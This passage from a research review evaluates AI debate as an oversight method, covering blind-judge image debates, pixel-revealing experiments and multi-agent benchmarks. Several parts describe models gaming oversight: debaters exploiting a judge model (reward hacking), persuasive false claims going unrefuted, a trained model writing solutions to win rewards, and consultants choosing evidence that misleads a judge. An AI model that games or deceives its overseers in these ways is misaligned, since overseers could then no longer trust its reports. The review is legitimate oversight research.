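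The models lost their advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to about 50 words a message and made them wait about as long as a person would before replying. Without these limits, models wrote almost 300 words a message and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

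These conversations are closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody argued for the other side. Policy positions also have no answer key, so the experiment doesn't show that people would pick the wrong side in a debate. When two equally capable models argue, both can produce claims quickly, so neither gains an advantage just by making more of them. But a judge who can't recognise false claims depends on the opponent to point them out. A false claim may take one sentence to make and several to refute, so a long debate could leave many false claims unanswered.

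Carro and colleagues' limit of 100 words a turn probably protected their human judges from this somewhat. But it can't have removed the debaters' persuasive power, because even the restricted models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment moved opinions by almost ten points. Most of this change faded within five to ten months, though that may be too late for oversight, where a verdict can become a training reward as soon as the judge gives it.

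Word limits have a similar role when the judge is a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* predicts that debaters trained with current methods will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this in the paper's experiments, but they may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

None of these studies has tested human judges against debaters trained on human verdicts. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no such training, so the ten-point gain may not hold against debaters that have learned from thousands of verdicts which false claims people accept.

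## How is accuracy measured when the judge cannot see the image?

When debaters argue about a story the judge cannot see, the judge can still read quotations that a program has checked against the text. In Adhikari and Lapata's experiments on images, the judge has no such check and must rely on what the debaters write. The accuracy figures from these experiments are easy to misread because they cover only the questions on which two models disagreed.

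Kenton and colleagues staged debates on image questions in 2024. Adhikari and Lapata later said they believe they were the first to study debate about images, but this can be true only of debates with a text-only judge.

### Finding the disputed questions

The debaters were four open vision-language models of about seven billion parameters each: two versions of Molmo (Molmo-O and Molmo-D), LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. Each model first answered every question by itself. Each of the six possible pairs then debated only the questions its two models had answered differently, called the pair's disagreement set.

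The questions came from three public test sets. MME has yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture shows Python code, covering 14 kinds of perception and reasoning. MMMU tests college-level knowledge in many subjects. MathVista draws on 28 older collections to test mathematical reasoning about pictures, such as judging which of two regions is larger. From MMMU and MathVista, the researchers kept only questions with a fixed list of answers.

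| Test set | Questions | Accuracy of the four models alone (%) | Questions disputed by each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 2,374 | 70.1 to 82.9 | 621 to 805 |
| MMMU | 847 | 38.4 to 46.8 | 460 to 535 |
| MathVista | 540 | 40.0 to 70.3 | 216 to 326 |

Qwen2.5-VL had the highest score on all three benchmarks. Every pair of models disagreed on more than half of the MMMU questions, which all four models usually got wrong, but on only about a quarter to a third of the MME questions.

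Adhikari and Lapata describe the models as arguing for what they believe, because each debater defends the answer it gave. This avoids asking a model to play a role, and it works for questions with more than two options. But "belief" means only the model's first answer, a looser standard than the one Carro and colleagues used. The self-contradictions in the debate over the hospital map suggest that some of these beliefs were probably guesses.

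### What the judge reads

The judge is a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. A debate runs as follows:

1. **Descriptions.** Each debater writes a general description of the image.
2. **Round one.** Each debater lists the details in the image that bear on the question, including the position, colour and size of objects. It then argues from these premises to its answer.
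3. **Round two.** Each debater reads the first round, identifies where it agrees and disagrees with its opponent, and writes a rebuttal.
4. **Scoring.** The judge receives the question, both answers, both descriptions and the transcript. It scores every premise from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility, and keeps only those with full marks on all three.
5. **Consistency.** The judge checks the surviving premises against the description that the same debater wrote.
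6. **Verdict.** The judge explains which answer is likely to be correct and names it. On a multiple-choice question, it may pick an option that neither debater defended.

For comparison, Adhikari and Lapata ran two rounds of open consultancy on the same disputed questions, in which one model defended its own answer to the same judge. The weaker models were wrong on more than half of these questions. Molmo-O, for example, began 69% of its consultancies with a wrong answer.

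### Accuracy on the disputed questions

| Accuracy on disputed questions (%) | Model alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |

Each row combines one model's disagreements with the other three models across all three test sets. Adhikari and Lapata don't state whether they weight questions or test sets equally. The first column shows how often that model's own answer was right. The consultancy column appears to cover the matches in which that model was the consultant.

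Unlike the other columns, the debate column counts each debate in two rows, one for each participant. A model's figure shows how often the judge was right in that model's debates, whichever side it argued. This overlap explains why the four debate figures are so similar.

It also means that most of the gains in the table are smaller than they look. In Molmo-O's row, accuracy rises from 30.7% to 59.3%, but Molmo-O's opponents were right more often than it was, so a judge who always voted against Molmo-O would also have beaten 30.7%.

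The row for Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model, is the most informative. A supervisor who trusted its answer would have been right on 55.0% of the disputed questions, compared with 59.9% after consultancy and 60.5% after debate. Debate therefore improved accuracy by 5.5 percentage points over trusting the model, but by only 0.6 points over consultancy. The row covers about 4,200 debates, and the same question can appear in up to three of them, so a difference of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance.

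Debate has a clearer advantage when the supervisor doesn't know which model is best. The four consultancy figures average about 53%, and the four debate figures about 59%. Choosing a debater at random would give about 42%, the average of the first column.

Two conflicting answers can't both be correct, so if the average debater is right 42% of the time, one of the two is right in about 84% of debates and neither is right in the other 16%. In those debates, the judge could succeed only by rejecting both answers.

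Accuracy differs widely between pairs of models, which the averages don't show. Adhikari and Lapata report that accuracy got worse when one model was much stronger than the other, as with Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O on MME. By their figures, Qwen2.5-VL scored 12.8 points higher on the 2,374 questions, or about 304 more correct answers. The two models disagreed on 670 questions. Since these have yes-or-no answers, one model was right each time, and Qwen2.5-VL must have been right on about 487 of them, or 73%. For this pair, a supervisor would have been more accurate by always trusting the stronger model than by judging the debate.

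### From disputed questions to all questions

A gain on disputed questions is smaller when averaged over the whole test. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. They agree on 700 and get 80% of those right, which gives 560 correct answers. The stronger model gets 55% of the other 300 right, which adds 165. Its overall accuracy is 725 out of 1,000, or 72.5%.

If a debate raises accuracy on the disputed questions from 55% to 60%, it produces 180 correct answers instead of 165. The total rises to 740, or 74%. The gain of five points has become 1.5 points, because only 30% of the questions were in dispute:

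overall gain = share of questions disputed × gain on disputed questions

The 140 questions to which both models gave the same wrong answer are still answered wrongly. In this example, they outnumber the 120 mistakes left on the disputed questions. A protocol that starts from disagreements can't correct an error that both models share, however good the judge is.

The same calculation gives a rough overall figure for the actual experiment. On average, Qwen2.5-VL disagreed with each of its three partner models on about 37% of questions. If every dispute counts equally, its 5.5-point gain from debate on the disputed questions becomes a gain of about two points over all questions. The gain from consultancy becomes about 1.8 points.

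Stronger models leave less room for improvement. Two models that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of questions. Raising accuracy by five points on those questions would add at most half a point overall.

Larger models were already well ahead of these debaters on MMMU in early 2025. In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported scores of 75.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 70.7% for GPT-4o and 57.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Larger models were not consistently ahead on MathVista, where the largest InternVL3 model scored 79.0%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 70.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66.8% and GPT-4o 60.0%. Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Adhikari and Lapata measured only 46.8% on MMMU for the same Qwen model, possibly because they used different prompts or a different selection of questions. These larger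 models are also more than a year old, so repeating the experiment with current debaters would probably require harder questions to produce as many disputes.

### Win rates, "deceptive" experts and "evasive" experts

Adhikari and Lapata also measured how often each debater persuaded the judge. A model's win rate is:

win rate = disputed questions on which the judge gives the model's answer ÷ all its disputed questions

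They call a model "deceptive" if it wins more often than it is right, and "evasive" if it wins less often than it should because it doesn't give the judge sufficient arguments when it is right. Neither word implies intent, so a model that misreads images by mistake but argues well would count as deceptive.

In the debates, win rates were close to accuracy on average and rose with it for every model except LLaVA-OneVision, whose win rate fell on the test sets where it was more accurate. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL won much more often than it was right. Adhikari and Lapata found no evasive models in either protocol.

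Part of the contrast between the protocols comes from their rules. Only one debater can win a debate, so the average win rate can't exceed 50%. Average accuracy on disputed questions was about 42%, so on average debaters could win at most about eight percentage points more often than they were right. A consultant has no opponent, so every consultant could win every time.

A model's win rate can match its accuracy even when the judge chooses badly. Suppose two models dispute 100 yes-or-no questions and each is right on 50. A judge who tosses a coin will give each model about 50 wins, which matches its accuracy, but the judge will be right only about half the time. To evaluate the judge, we need to count how often each model wins when it is right and when it is wrong.

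### Four missing controls

The whole procedure raised accuracy from 55.0% to 60.5%, but this result doesn't show which part was responsible. The procedure adds a larger model, two written descriptions, an exchange of arguments and much more computation. A fair test needs a separate control for each likely explanation.

| Control | What it would measure | Did Adhikari and Lapata run it? |
|---|---|---|
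| Judge with the question alone | What the judge knows or can guess without the image | No |
| Judge with both descriptions but no debate | How much the descriptions contribute | No |
| Vote among several answers | What extra attempts achieve without any argument | No |
| Other methods at equal computing cost | Whether debate is the best use of the computation | No |

They compared debate only with each model alone and with consultancy. Consultancy keeps the same judge but removes both the second model's description and its arguments, so even a clear win for debate over consultancy could come from the second description rather than the rebuttals. The same gaps matter for any later blind judge, including the dialectic one that Ranaldi and Ranaldi described in 2026.

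Some questions about images can be answered without the image. One MMMU question asks how many molecules of saccharin can be made from 30 carbon, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen atoms. A model that remembers saccharin's formula, C₇H₅NO₃S, can work this out. There is only enough carbon and oxygen for four molecules, and enough of the other elements for more, so the answer is four. A blind judge could therefore pick the right side in a debate on this question without any help from the debaters.

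Results from geometry problems show how large this effect can be. In *CapGeo-Bench* (2025), the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 62.2% with neither the figure nor a description of it. A written description raised its score to 66.1% on one version of the test and 74.9% on another. The descriptions helped, but reporting only the final scores would have greatly overstated how much. Elasky and colleagues had a comparable baseline for the judges in their text experiments, and it showed that some of the debates added nothing.

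Gou and colleagues come closest to supplying this control, in a setup without debate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the strongest of Adhikari and Lapata's debaters, wrote a description of each image and a tentative answer. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, then read both and gave the final answer. It was instructed to keep the tentative answer unless it had enough evidence that the answer was wrong.

Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 62.0% on MMMU and from 42.0% to 47.5% on average across seven tests of visual mathematics and science, but it hardly changed on MathVista (70.3% to 70.0%). These scores cover all questions, not only disputed ones, so they can't serve as the missing control. They do show that a text-only reader can improve a vision-language model's answers without a second expert, and by more than the two points that debate seems to have added overall.

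A vote between two models that disagree is always a tie, but the researchers could have counted the votes of all four models, which had already answered every question. They could also have asked one model the same question several times and taken its most common answer.

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested such votes on 500 questions each from MME and MathVista. All the models could see the image. The table compares one direct answer with a vote among five step-by-step answers and with three forms of multi-agent debate. In ordinary consensus debate, three copies of a model discuss the question. In the varied version, each copy also follows a different method of reasoning. In the adversarial version, one copy has to challenge the other.

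| MME / MathVista accuracy (%) | One answer | Vote of five | Consensus debate | Varied consensus debate | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4 / 64.8 | 76.8 / 67.0 | 72.4 / 67.8 | 78.2 / 65.6 | 57.8 / 64.2 |
| InternVL3-14B | 76.8 / 66.8 | 82.6 / 68.8 | 82.2 / 71.8 | 86.4 / 69.2 | 66.4 / 69.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.6 / 57.0 | 63.2 / 59.4 | 71.2 / 59.6 | 76.0 / 56.2 | 61.8 / 51.4 |

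With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vote added 3.4 points on MME and 2.2 on MathVista. Both gains are at least as large as the two points estimated above for debate before a blind judge, although differences of this size are uncertain with 500 questions. But voting lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on MME by more than nine points. The varied consensus debate did best on MME for all three models, but it takes nine turns, while the vote takes five answers.

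Gou and colleagues estimate computation by multiplying a model's size by the number of tokens it writes. In Adhikari and Lapata's debates, each debater wrote about 440 tokens over the two rounds, and the judge wrote about 740. Since the judge is more than four times the size of a debater, it accounts for roughly four-fifths of the total. A 7B model could write about 4,200 tokens with the same computation, enough for 20 answers of 200 tokens each. This estimate leaves out the descriptions and the reading of the transcript, both of which would add to the computation debate uses. At equal computation, one debate should therefore be compared with a vote among at least 20 answers from Qwen2.5-VL.

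### In what sense is the judge weaker?

Research on oversight is about weak judges supervising strong models, but this judge has more than four times as many parameters as each debater and comes from a family of models trained to reason at length. In the first version of the study, from May 2025, Adhikari and Lapata described the judge as a "weaker" model. In the final abstract they call it "blind", which is more accurate.

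The judge is weaker than the debaters only in that it cannot see the image. This is a severe handicap on a question such as whether a blue umbrella is under a black one. It may matter little on a mathematics problem with a simple diagram once a debater has reported the measurements, and the judge may then be the best reasoner of the three. Adhikari and Lapata found that the judge contributed a great deal on MMMU, where all four debaters scored poorly. A larger model's knowledge would also help most on MMMU, with or without a debate.

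In Gou and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of a better reasoner varied from test to test in the same way. Having Qwen3-8B read Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output raised the score on MathVision, a set of difficult competition-style problems, from 25.8% to 40.4%, but did not change the score on MathVista. The two models are about the same size, so the gain on MathVision probably comes from Qwen3-8B's training in reasoning.

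Adhikari and Lapata's result is best understood as a division of labour, in which small models look at the image and a larger one reasons about what they report. That may be useful in practice, but it doesn't show that a judge who reasons less well than the debaters could supervise them. Repeating the experiment with a text-only judge of at most seven billion parameters would test that. If accuracy fell to what the debaters achieve alone, the original gain would more likely have come from the larger judge's ability.

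### Invented visual detail

Vision-language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they describe things that aren't in the picture. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model could mislead the judge with a hallucinated description. Their scoring instructions may make this more likely.

Under those instructions, a premise is credible if it "provides as much detail of the topic of the debate" as possible. An invented detail can meet this standard as well as a real one, and a debater who honestly reports that part of the image is unclear may score lower. The judge must also mark down any premise that a debater took from its description instead of from the image, but cannot tell which premises those are.

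The consistency check has a similar weakness. It compares a debater's argument with the same debater's description, so a model that makes the same mistake in both will pass. The judge's instructions don't include comparing the two debaters' descriptions, which would at least reveal an object that only one of them mentions.

In one published judgment, for example, the question was whether an image contained fewer gray cars than small metallic minivans. Debater A argued for "yes" on the grounds that there were two gray cars and one minivan. Two is not fewer than one, so A's counts supported "no", but the judge repeated A's conclusion without noticing the contradiction.

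Debater B argued for "no", claiming that one of the two gray cars was really a tandem bicycle and the other was the minivan. B's description of the image also mentioned a tandem bicycle, while A's mentioned only clouds and sky. The judge gave B top marks for credibility and consistency, concluded that there was one gray car and one minivan, and answered "no". It treated B's description as support for B's argument, although the same model had written both. The judge would have reasoned the same way if B had imagined the bicycle.

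The Molmo models can point to a location in the image as evidence, but a blind judge can't look at what is there. The judge has to rely on the opposing debater to catch errors, and that debater must see the image correctly and describe the error convincingly. Two models of this size will often fail at both.

Training could make the descriptions worse. Gou and colleagues rewarded their vision-language model whenever a text-only reader reached the correct answer from its description. The model soon began writing solutions instead of descriptions, and the researchers had to add a penalty to stop it. An answer key decided those rewards. If a blind judge's verdict decided them instead, training would reward the model for reporting whatever persuaded the judge, whether or not it was in the image.

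### Training models on the judge's verdicts

Adhikari and Lapata also used the judge's verdicts as training data. The 32B model turned each verdict into a short explanation, written "as if you can see the image", that did not mention the debate. They then trained four vision-language models to produce these explanations from the image and the question. They trained on disputes from two of the test sets and tested on the third.

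Each cell below lists accuracy before training, after training on consultancy verdicts, and after training on debate verdicts, in that order.

| Accuracy (%) | MMMU | MME | MathVista | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.5 / 33.3 / 36.6 | 69.1 / 59.3 / 75.4 | 33.7 / 37.6 / 44.4 | 56.0 / 50.4 / 62.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 46.4 / 47.2 / 49.4 | 74.6 / 84.9 / 85.4 | 68.5 / 69.4 / 70.2 | 67.4 / 74.2 / 75.2 |
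| Qwen2-VL | 44.5 / 49.9 / 51.1 | 77.5 / 88.5 / 87.8 | 56.7 / 47.6 / 53.0 | 67.1 / 74.0 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 46.6 / 51.1 / 51.9 | 82.9 / 87.5 / 87.4 | 70.3 / 58.5 / 71.5 | 73.0 / 75.2 / 77.2 |

Training on debate verdicts raised every model's overall score by 4 to 8 points, including those of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, which had not taken part in any debates. It also led to higher overall scores than training on consultancy verdicts, although there were half as many debate verdicts.

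The last column weights every question equally, and 63% of the questions come from MME. It therefore doesn't show that Qwen2-VL fell from 56.7% to 53.0% on MathVista after training on debate verdicts. Adhikari and Lapata describe the gains as consistent across test sets, which isn't true of Qwen2-VL.

On MME, the three stronger models did about equally well with debate and consultancy verdicts. Debate's advantage for these models came from MMMU and MathVista, largely because consultancy verdicts had made the two Qwen models worse at mathematics. For LLaVA-OneVision, the size of the advantage also depended on the training setup. Its advantage on MME was 1.8 points in the first version of the study and 0.5 in the final version.

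The training's success is surprising because the researchers used every verdict, right or wrong, and the judge was wrong in about 41% of debates. The models may have learned to write out their reasoning before answering, which can help even if many of the examples end in a wrong answer. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL gained the most on MME, and Adhikari and Lapata describe LLaVA-OneVision as lacking reasoning abilities before the training. Experimenters could test this by training the same models on explanations that the 32B model wrote from the descriptions alone, with no debate. If those worked as well, the improvement would come from copying a larger model's style of reasoning, and the debaters' arguments would have added little.

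## What changes when the judge sees the image?

A blind judge has to rely on the debaters to know what is in an image. A judge who sees part of the image can check their claims, and one who sees all of it can also answer without them. In the first group of experiments below, debaters choose which parts the judge sees. In the second, everyone sees the whole image, and most of the debates are consensus debates, which don't test oversight.

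### When debaters reveal the image piece by piece

Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2018 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole digit. One defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels out of the 784 in the image, and could not use words. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels.

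With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, the same change raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

Revealed pixels are like verified quotations, in that a debater can't invent them but can choose misleading ones. The judge did well even though a dishonest debater chose half of what it saw. But Irving and colleagues compared debate only with showing the judge random pixels. A single helpful agent might have chosen six pixels that were just as informative, so the result doesn't show that the judge needed two opposing debaters.

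In 2026, researchers repeated the experiment with consultancy as a comparison. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), each with ten classes. They also made a "whitened" version of each dataset, removing the simple statistical differences between classes so the judge had to rely on more complex patterns.

The researchers divided each image into 36 patches and let the judge see four. In consultancy, one agent names a class and chooses all four patches. In debate, the first agent names a class and chooses two patches, and its opponent chooses two that make the judge doubt that class. The agents are search programs that can work out how the judge will respond to any set of patches.

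The first agent does not have to defend the truth, unlike the honest debater of 2018. It names whichever class it expects to score best with the judge. The researchers therefore measured how often that class was correct, which depends on whether the protocol makes naming the correct class the best way to win.

### Why consultancy got worse and debate did not

The researchers also varied how hard the agents tried to exploit the judge, using a technique called quantilization. Each agent ranked its possible choices from best to worst for itself, then picked at random from the top of the list. An agent limited to the top choice always makes its best move, while one that picks from the whole list reveals random patches.

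At the random end, the first agent names the class with the highest average score across all 58,905 possible sets of four patches, effectively a vote among random views of the image. The table compares this method with both protocols at full pressure, using a judge with no training yet on patches chosen by an agent.

| Correct class named (%) | Average of random views | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
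| MNIST | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.5 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

Consultancy got worse by 3 to 23 percentage points on all six collections as the pressure increased. The judge had learned from random patches, so it made mistakes on unusual combinations. With 58,905 sets to choose from, a consultant can often find one that makes a wrong class look almost certain, and it is more likely to do so the harder it searches.

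In a debate, the opponent chooses half of the patches, so it can spoil a misleading combination that works only if all four are in place. The first agent does better to name a class that the judge will favour whatever the opponent reveals, and this is usually the correct one. Debate results therefore stayed close to the average of random views.

But with equally strong agents, it beat that average by only 0.4 to 2.9 points, even at the best level of pressure for each collection. The opponent kept the first agent away from misleading patches but added little information. The judge also treated every patch as randomly chosen, so it couldn't give a claim extra credit for surviving an opponent's attack.

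The average of random views was also hard to beat because random patches of these images usually suggest the right class. Averaging would work much less well for questions about a novel's plot, because a few random lines would seldom answer them.

On MNIST, the 2026 judge was right 60.6% of the time with one random set of four patches, but averaging over many such sets raised its accuracy to 93.5%. In 2018, Irving and colleagues compared debate with a single random selection, so their result may show a larger benefit from an opponent than a comparison with repeated random selections would.

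### Judges trained on the evidence they receive

The researchers then trained a new judge for each protocol, using the correct answers and the patches that the protocol produced. These judges also saw which class the first agent had named. Each protocol could test 1,296 sets of patches per image. The consultant chose its sets at random, while in debate the first agent tried 36 pairs and its opponent tried 36 replies to each.

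With these judges, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. On MNIST, the consultant named the correct class 94.4% of the time, compared with 93.4% to 94.1% for debate under three different scoring rules. On whitened FashionMNIST, the figures were 75.5% for consultancy and 75.4% to 76.2% for debate. When the agents took turns choosing one patch at a time instead of two, accuracy fell to about 88% on MNIST and 67% on whitened FashionMNIST. The researchers had no clear explanation for this.

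The trained judges had mostly learned to believe the first agent. The agent still couldn't lie freely, because a judge trained on correct answers also learned to score a claim lower when the patches contradicted it. Training had removed much of the weakness that consultants exploited earlier, so the opponent had fewer of the judge's errors to prevent.

In a smaller run, debate and voting can be compared on the same number of patch sets. On whitened FashionMNIST, with 256 sets each, debate still beat voting, which averages over random views, by 71.6% to 64.4%. A consultant with 324 sets did better than both, at 73.6%. On CIFAR-10, with 144 sets each, debate scored 46.0%, voting 45.8% and consultancy 44.9%. These differences are too small to favour any of the three.

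One scoring rule caused a problem that could also affect text debates. The opponent had to name a class and could choose the same one as the first agent. When it did, neither agent gained anything from the judge's verdict, so neither had a reason to reveal useful patches. A judge who couldn't see the named classes was then right only about 58% of the time on MNIST, no better than with random patches. Accuracy rose to 87.8% when the opponent had to wait until all four patches were visible before naming its class.

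None of these agents could explain anything. The researchers tried letting them send one bit of information with each patch, but accuracy hardly changed, and the first agent mostly used its bits to repeat the class it had already named. The researchers suggest that arguments may matter more when a judge has the evidence but can't do the reasoning. Testing that requires debaters that use language and a judge who can see the image they are discussing.

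### When everyone sees the whole image

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran debates in which the judge could see the image. Their image questions came from MMMU, which Adhikari and Lapata later used with a judge that couldn't see the images. Debate beat consultancy on both the image questions and the text tasks. Compared with direct answering, debate had mixed results on tasks without an information gap.

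Kenton and colleagues used only 128 image questions. If a judge is right on 70% of them, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. They also didn't compare debate with a vote among several direct answers from the judge.

Later work on full images has concentrated on consensus debate. The broadest comparison is M3MAD-Bench, from January 2026. Li and colleagues tested nine models on 500 questions from each of 13 collections, seven with text alone and six with images. The image collections are MME, MathVista, MathVision, PathVQA (images of diseased tissue), MME-Reasoning (logical reasoning) and VisualPuzzles.

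The methods were those described in the previous section. Of the three kinds of debate, the adversarial version most resembles an argumentative debate, but it uses the same model for every role, so it doesn't test oversight by a weaker judge.

PathVQA has a large effect on the averages, so each cell below gives a figure for all six image collections, followed by one that leaves out PathVQA.

| Average accuracy (%) | One answer | Vote of five | Consensus debate | Varied consensus debate | Adversarial debate |
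|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2 / 45.1 | 44.2 / 47.7 | 47.6 / 48.6 | 48.0 / 48.3 | 39.0 / 41.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.7 / 49.3 | 46.4 / 49.3 | 50.9 / 50.7 | 51.1 / 51.2 | 39.1 / 39.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3 / 45.3 | 39.9 / 44.3 | 43.7 / 46.6 | 44.4 / 45.8 | 37.9 / 41.3 |

Across all six collections, both kinds of consensus debate beat the vote by about three to five points. Without PathVQA, the advantage shrinks to between 0.6 and 2.3 points. The vote did badly on PathVQA because it used step-by-step answers, which make these models much less accurate on that collection. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's PathVQA score fell from 45.4% to 26.0% with a single step-by-step answer, before any voting. In the varied debate, one of the three copies answers directly, which may have protected it from this drop. A fairer comparison would give the vote the same mixture of prompts as the debate.

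Nobody has compared the methods using equal compute, so we don't know whether the remaining advantage would hold. Both kinds of debate involve more turns than the vote has answers. Each turn also takes more compute than an independent answer, since the model has to read what the others wrote. Li and colleagues found that both kinds of consensus debate used far more tokens than a single model and took longer.

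*DREAM* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts for the same three kinds of debate. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a three-round consensus debate used 9.4 million prompt tokens and reached an average accuracy of 47.0%. The varied version used about three times as many, 28.0 million, and reached 47.3%. A vote using that many tokens could include many more than five answers.

Adversarial debate did worse than a single direct answer for all three models in the table. It also did badly on text, where Llama 3.1 8B averaged 38.2% with it and 51.0% without it. Li and colleagues think that forced disagreement introduces misleading arguments that lead weak models to wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that adversarial debates can also stop too early, before the models have established what is in the image. Neither explanation has been tested separately, but the gap between adversarial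 debate and direct answering was smaller for stronger models.

### Errors that all the debaters share

Li and colleagues read 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer to find out why they failed. In 65, the models reinforced one another's mistakes. In another 17, a model gave the correct answer during the debate, but the final step didn't select it. In the other 18, a model abandoned a correct answer to join a wrong consensus, or the discussion became repetitive or stopped following its format.

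Extra rounds did little to fix this. Accuracy levelled off or fluctuated, because arguments in later rounds persuaded some models to drop correct answers as well as wrong ones. Li and colleagues report better results from adding participants, but their evidence on images is limited. On MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66.6% with two copies, 66.4% with five and 70.2% with six, so the improvement depends on the jump from five copies to six.

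Using different models didn't solve the problem either. On three image collections, a mixed group averaged 61.9% in ordinary consensus debate, while three copies of the best model averaged 62.6%. Mixing models raised the adversarial debate average from 46.0% with the best single model to 49.6%, still much lower than consensus debate. Different models may misread an image in the same way.

Debate could in principle correct errors that the participants share, which a vote can't, if it made them check their assumptions against the image. Several recent methods try to prompt this check by asking models to show where in the image their evidence is.

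### Pointing to the evidence

In *Seeing Before Agreeing*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked whether agreement between models is more trustworthy when they rely on the same part of an image. Three vision-language models answered 300 questions and drew boxes around their evidence. When all three agreed and their boxes matched, the answer was right in 92 of 107 cases, or 86%. When they agreed but their boxes didn't match, it was right in 66 of 85, or 78%. When they disagreed, accuracy was 53%.

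The difference between 86% and 78% could be chance in a sample this small (p is about 0.14). Matching boxes also don't rule out a shared mistake, since in 15 cases all three models looked at the same place and gave a wrong answer. Still, Wang and colleagues used the idea to design a consensus method called EAGLE:

1. **Type of evidence.** A small language model decides whether the question is about one object, a relation between objects, the whole scene or a fine detail.
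2. **First answers.** Each of three vision-language models answers independently, draws boxes around its evidence and states what the boxes show.
3. **Comparison.** The system checks whether the answers agree, the boxes overlap sufficiently and the statements are compatible. If so, it stops.
4. **Revision.** Otherwise, each model reads the others' answers and evidence, looks at the image again and may change its answer.
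5. **Decision.** The system looks for an answer that at least two models support with matching evidence, starting with the most popular. If there isn't one, the answer with the most votes wins.

EAGLE averaged 72.7% accuracy on six collections of image questions, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary consensus debate among the same models followed by a vote. EAGLE also used slightly fewer calls to the vision-language models, 4.1 per question against 4.3. When Wang and colleagues removed the boxes, accuracy on four of the collections fell by 3.3 points, so the boxes seem to help.

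That gain holds against a debate that ends in a vote and uses about the same number of calls, but it has not been shown to hold against voting without a debate. The study's main comparison with a plain vote uses repeated answers from one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, which averaged 66.4%. Much of EAGLE's advantage over that result could come from using three different models. The study lacks a control for this, a vote among the three models' first answers, which would take only three calls.

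In the published example, three models answer a question about the colour of a person's backpack. Two correctly answer "gray", while the third mistakes a nearby white chair for the backpack and answers "white". The third model corrects itself after seeing the others' boxes, but a majority vote on the first answers would already have been right.

### Looking for evidence against an answer

EAGLE compares the evidence that models give for their answers. Lu and Su (2026), in *Dialectic-Med*, have one participant look for evidence against an answer instead. Their method is a dialectic protocol for medical images, with three roles that roughly match thesis, counterclaim and synthesis:

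- **Proponent.** It examines the image and proposes a diagnosis with reasons.
- **Opponent.** It works out what else should be visible if the diagnosis were correct, then searches the image for regions that contradict it.
- **Mediator.** It weighs both sides in a graph that combines their evidence, and gives the final diagnosis.

Lu and Su take the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory earns trust by surviving serious attempts to refute it. They argue that in ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a model tends instead to settle on a diagnosis early and then make up visual details that support it. An opponent assigned to find contradictions has a reason to look at parts of the image that the proponent ignored.

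In the paper's example, the proponent suspects pneumonia. The opponent replies that there should be a cloudy area in the lung, but the costophrenic angle, the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, is sharp. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a sharp angle is mainly evidence against fluid around the lung, and pneumonia often occurs without it. The opponent may have described the region correctly and still drawn the wrong conclusion, so the mediator needs medical knowledge as well as access to the image.

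Lu and Su report state-of-the-art results on three collections of medical questions and a 12.5% improvement in how faithfully explanations reflect the image. They describe the gains relative to single-agent baselines. Without a comparison to a vote that uses the same amount of computation, those gains could come from additional attempts at the diagnosis. A second useful control would give the opponent the same amount of computation but let it search for any relevant region, to test whether looking for contradictions is what helps.

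*Debate with Images*, which Fang, Hou and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to detect deceptive behaviour in vision-language models. It ties the discussion to the picture by zooming in on parts of it. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on ordinary questions, where it was less accurate than one direct answer. It averaged 41.4% against 45.2% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 46.4% against 49.7% with InternVL3-8B. It also did no better than a vote of five with either model.

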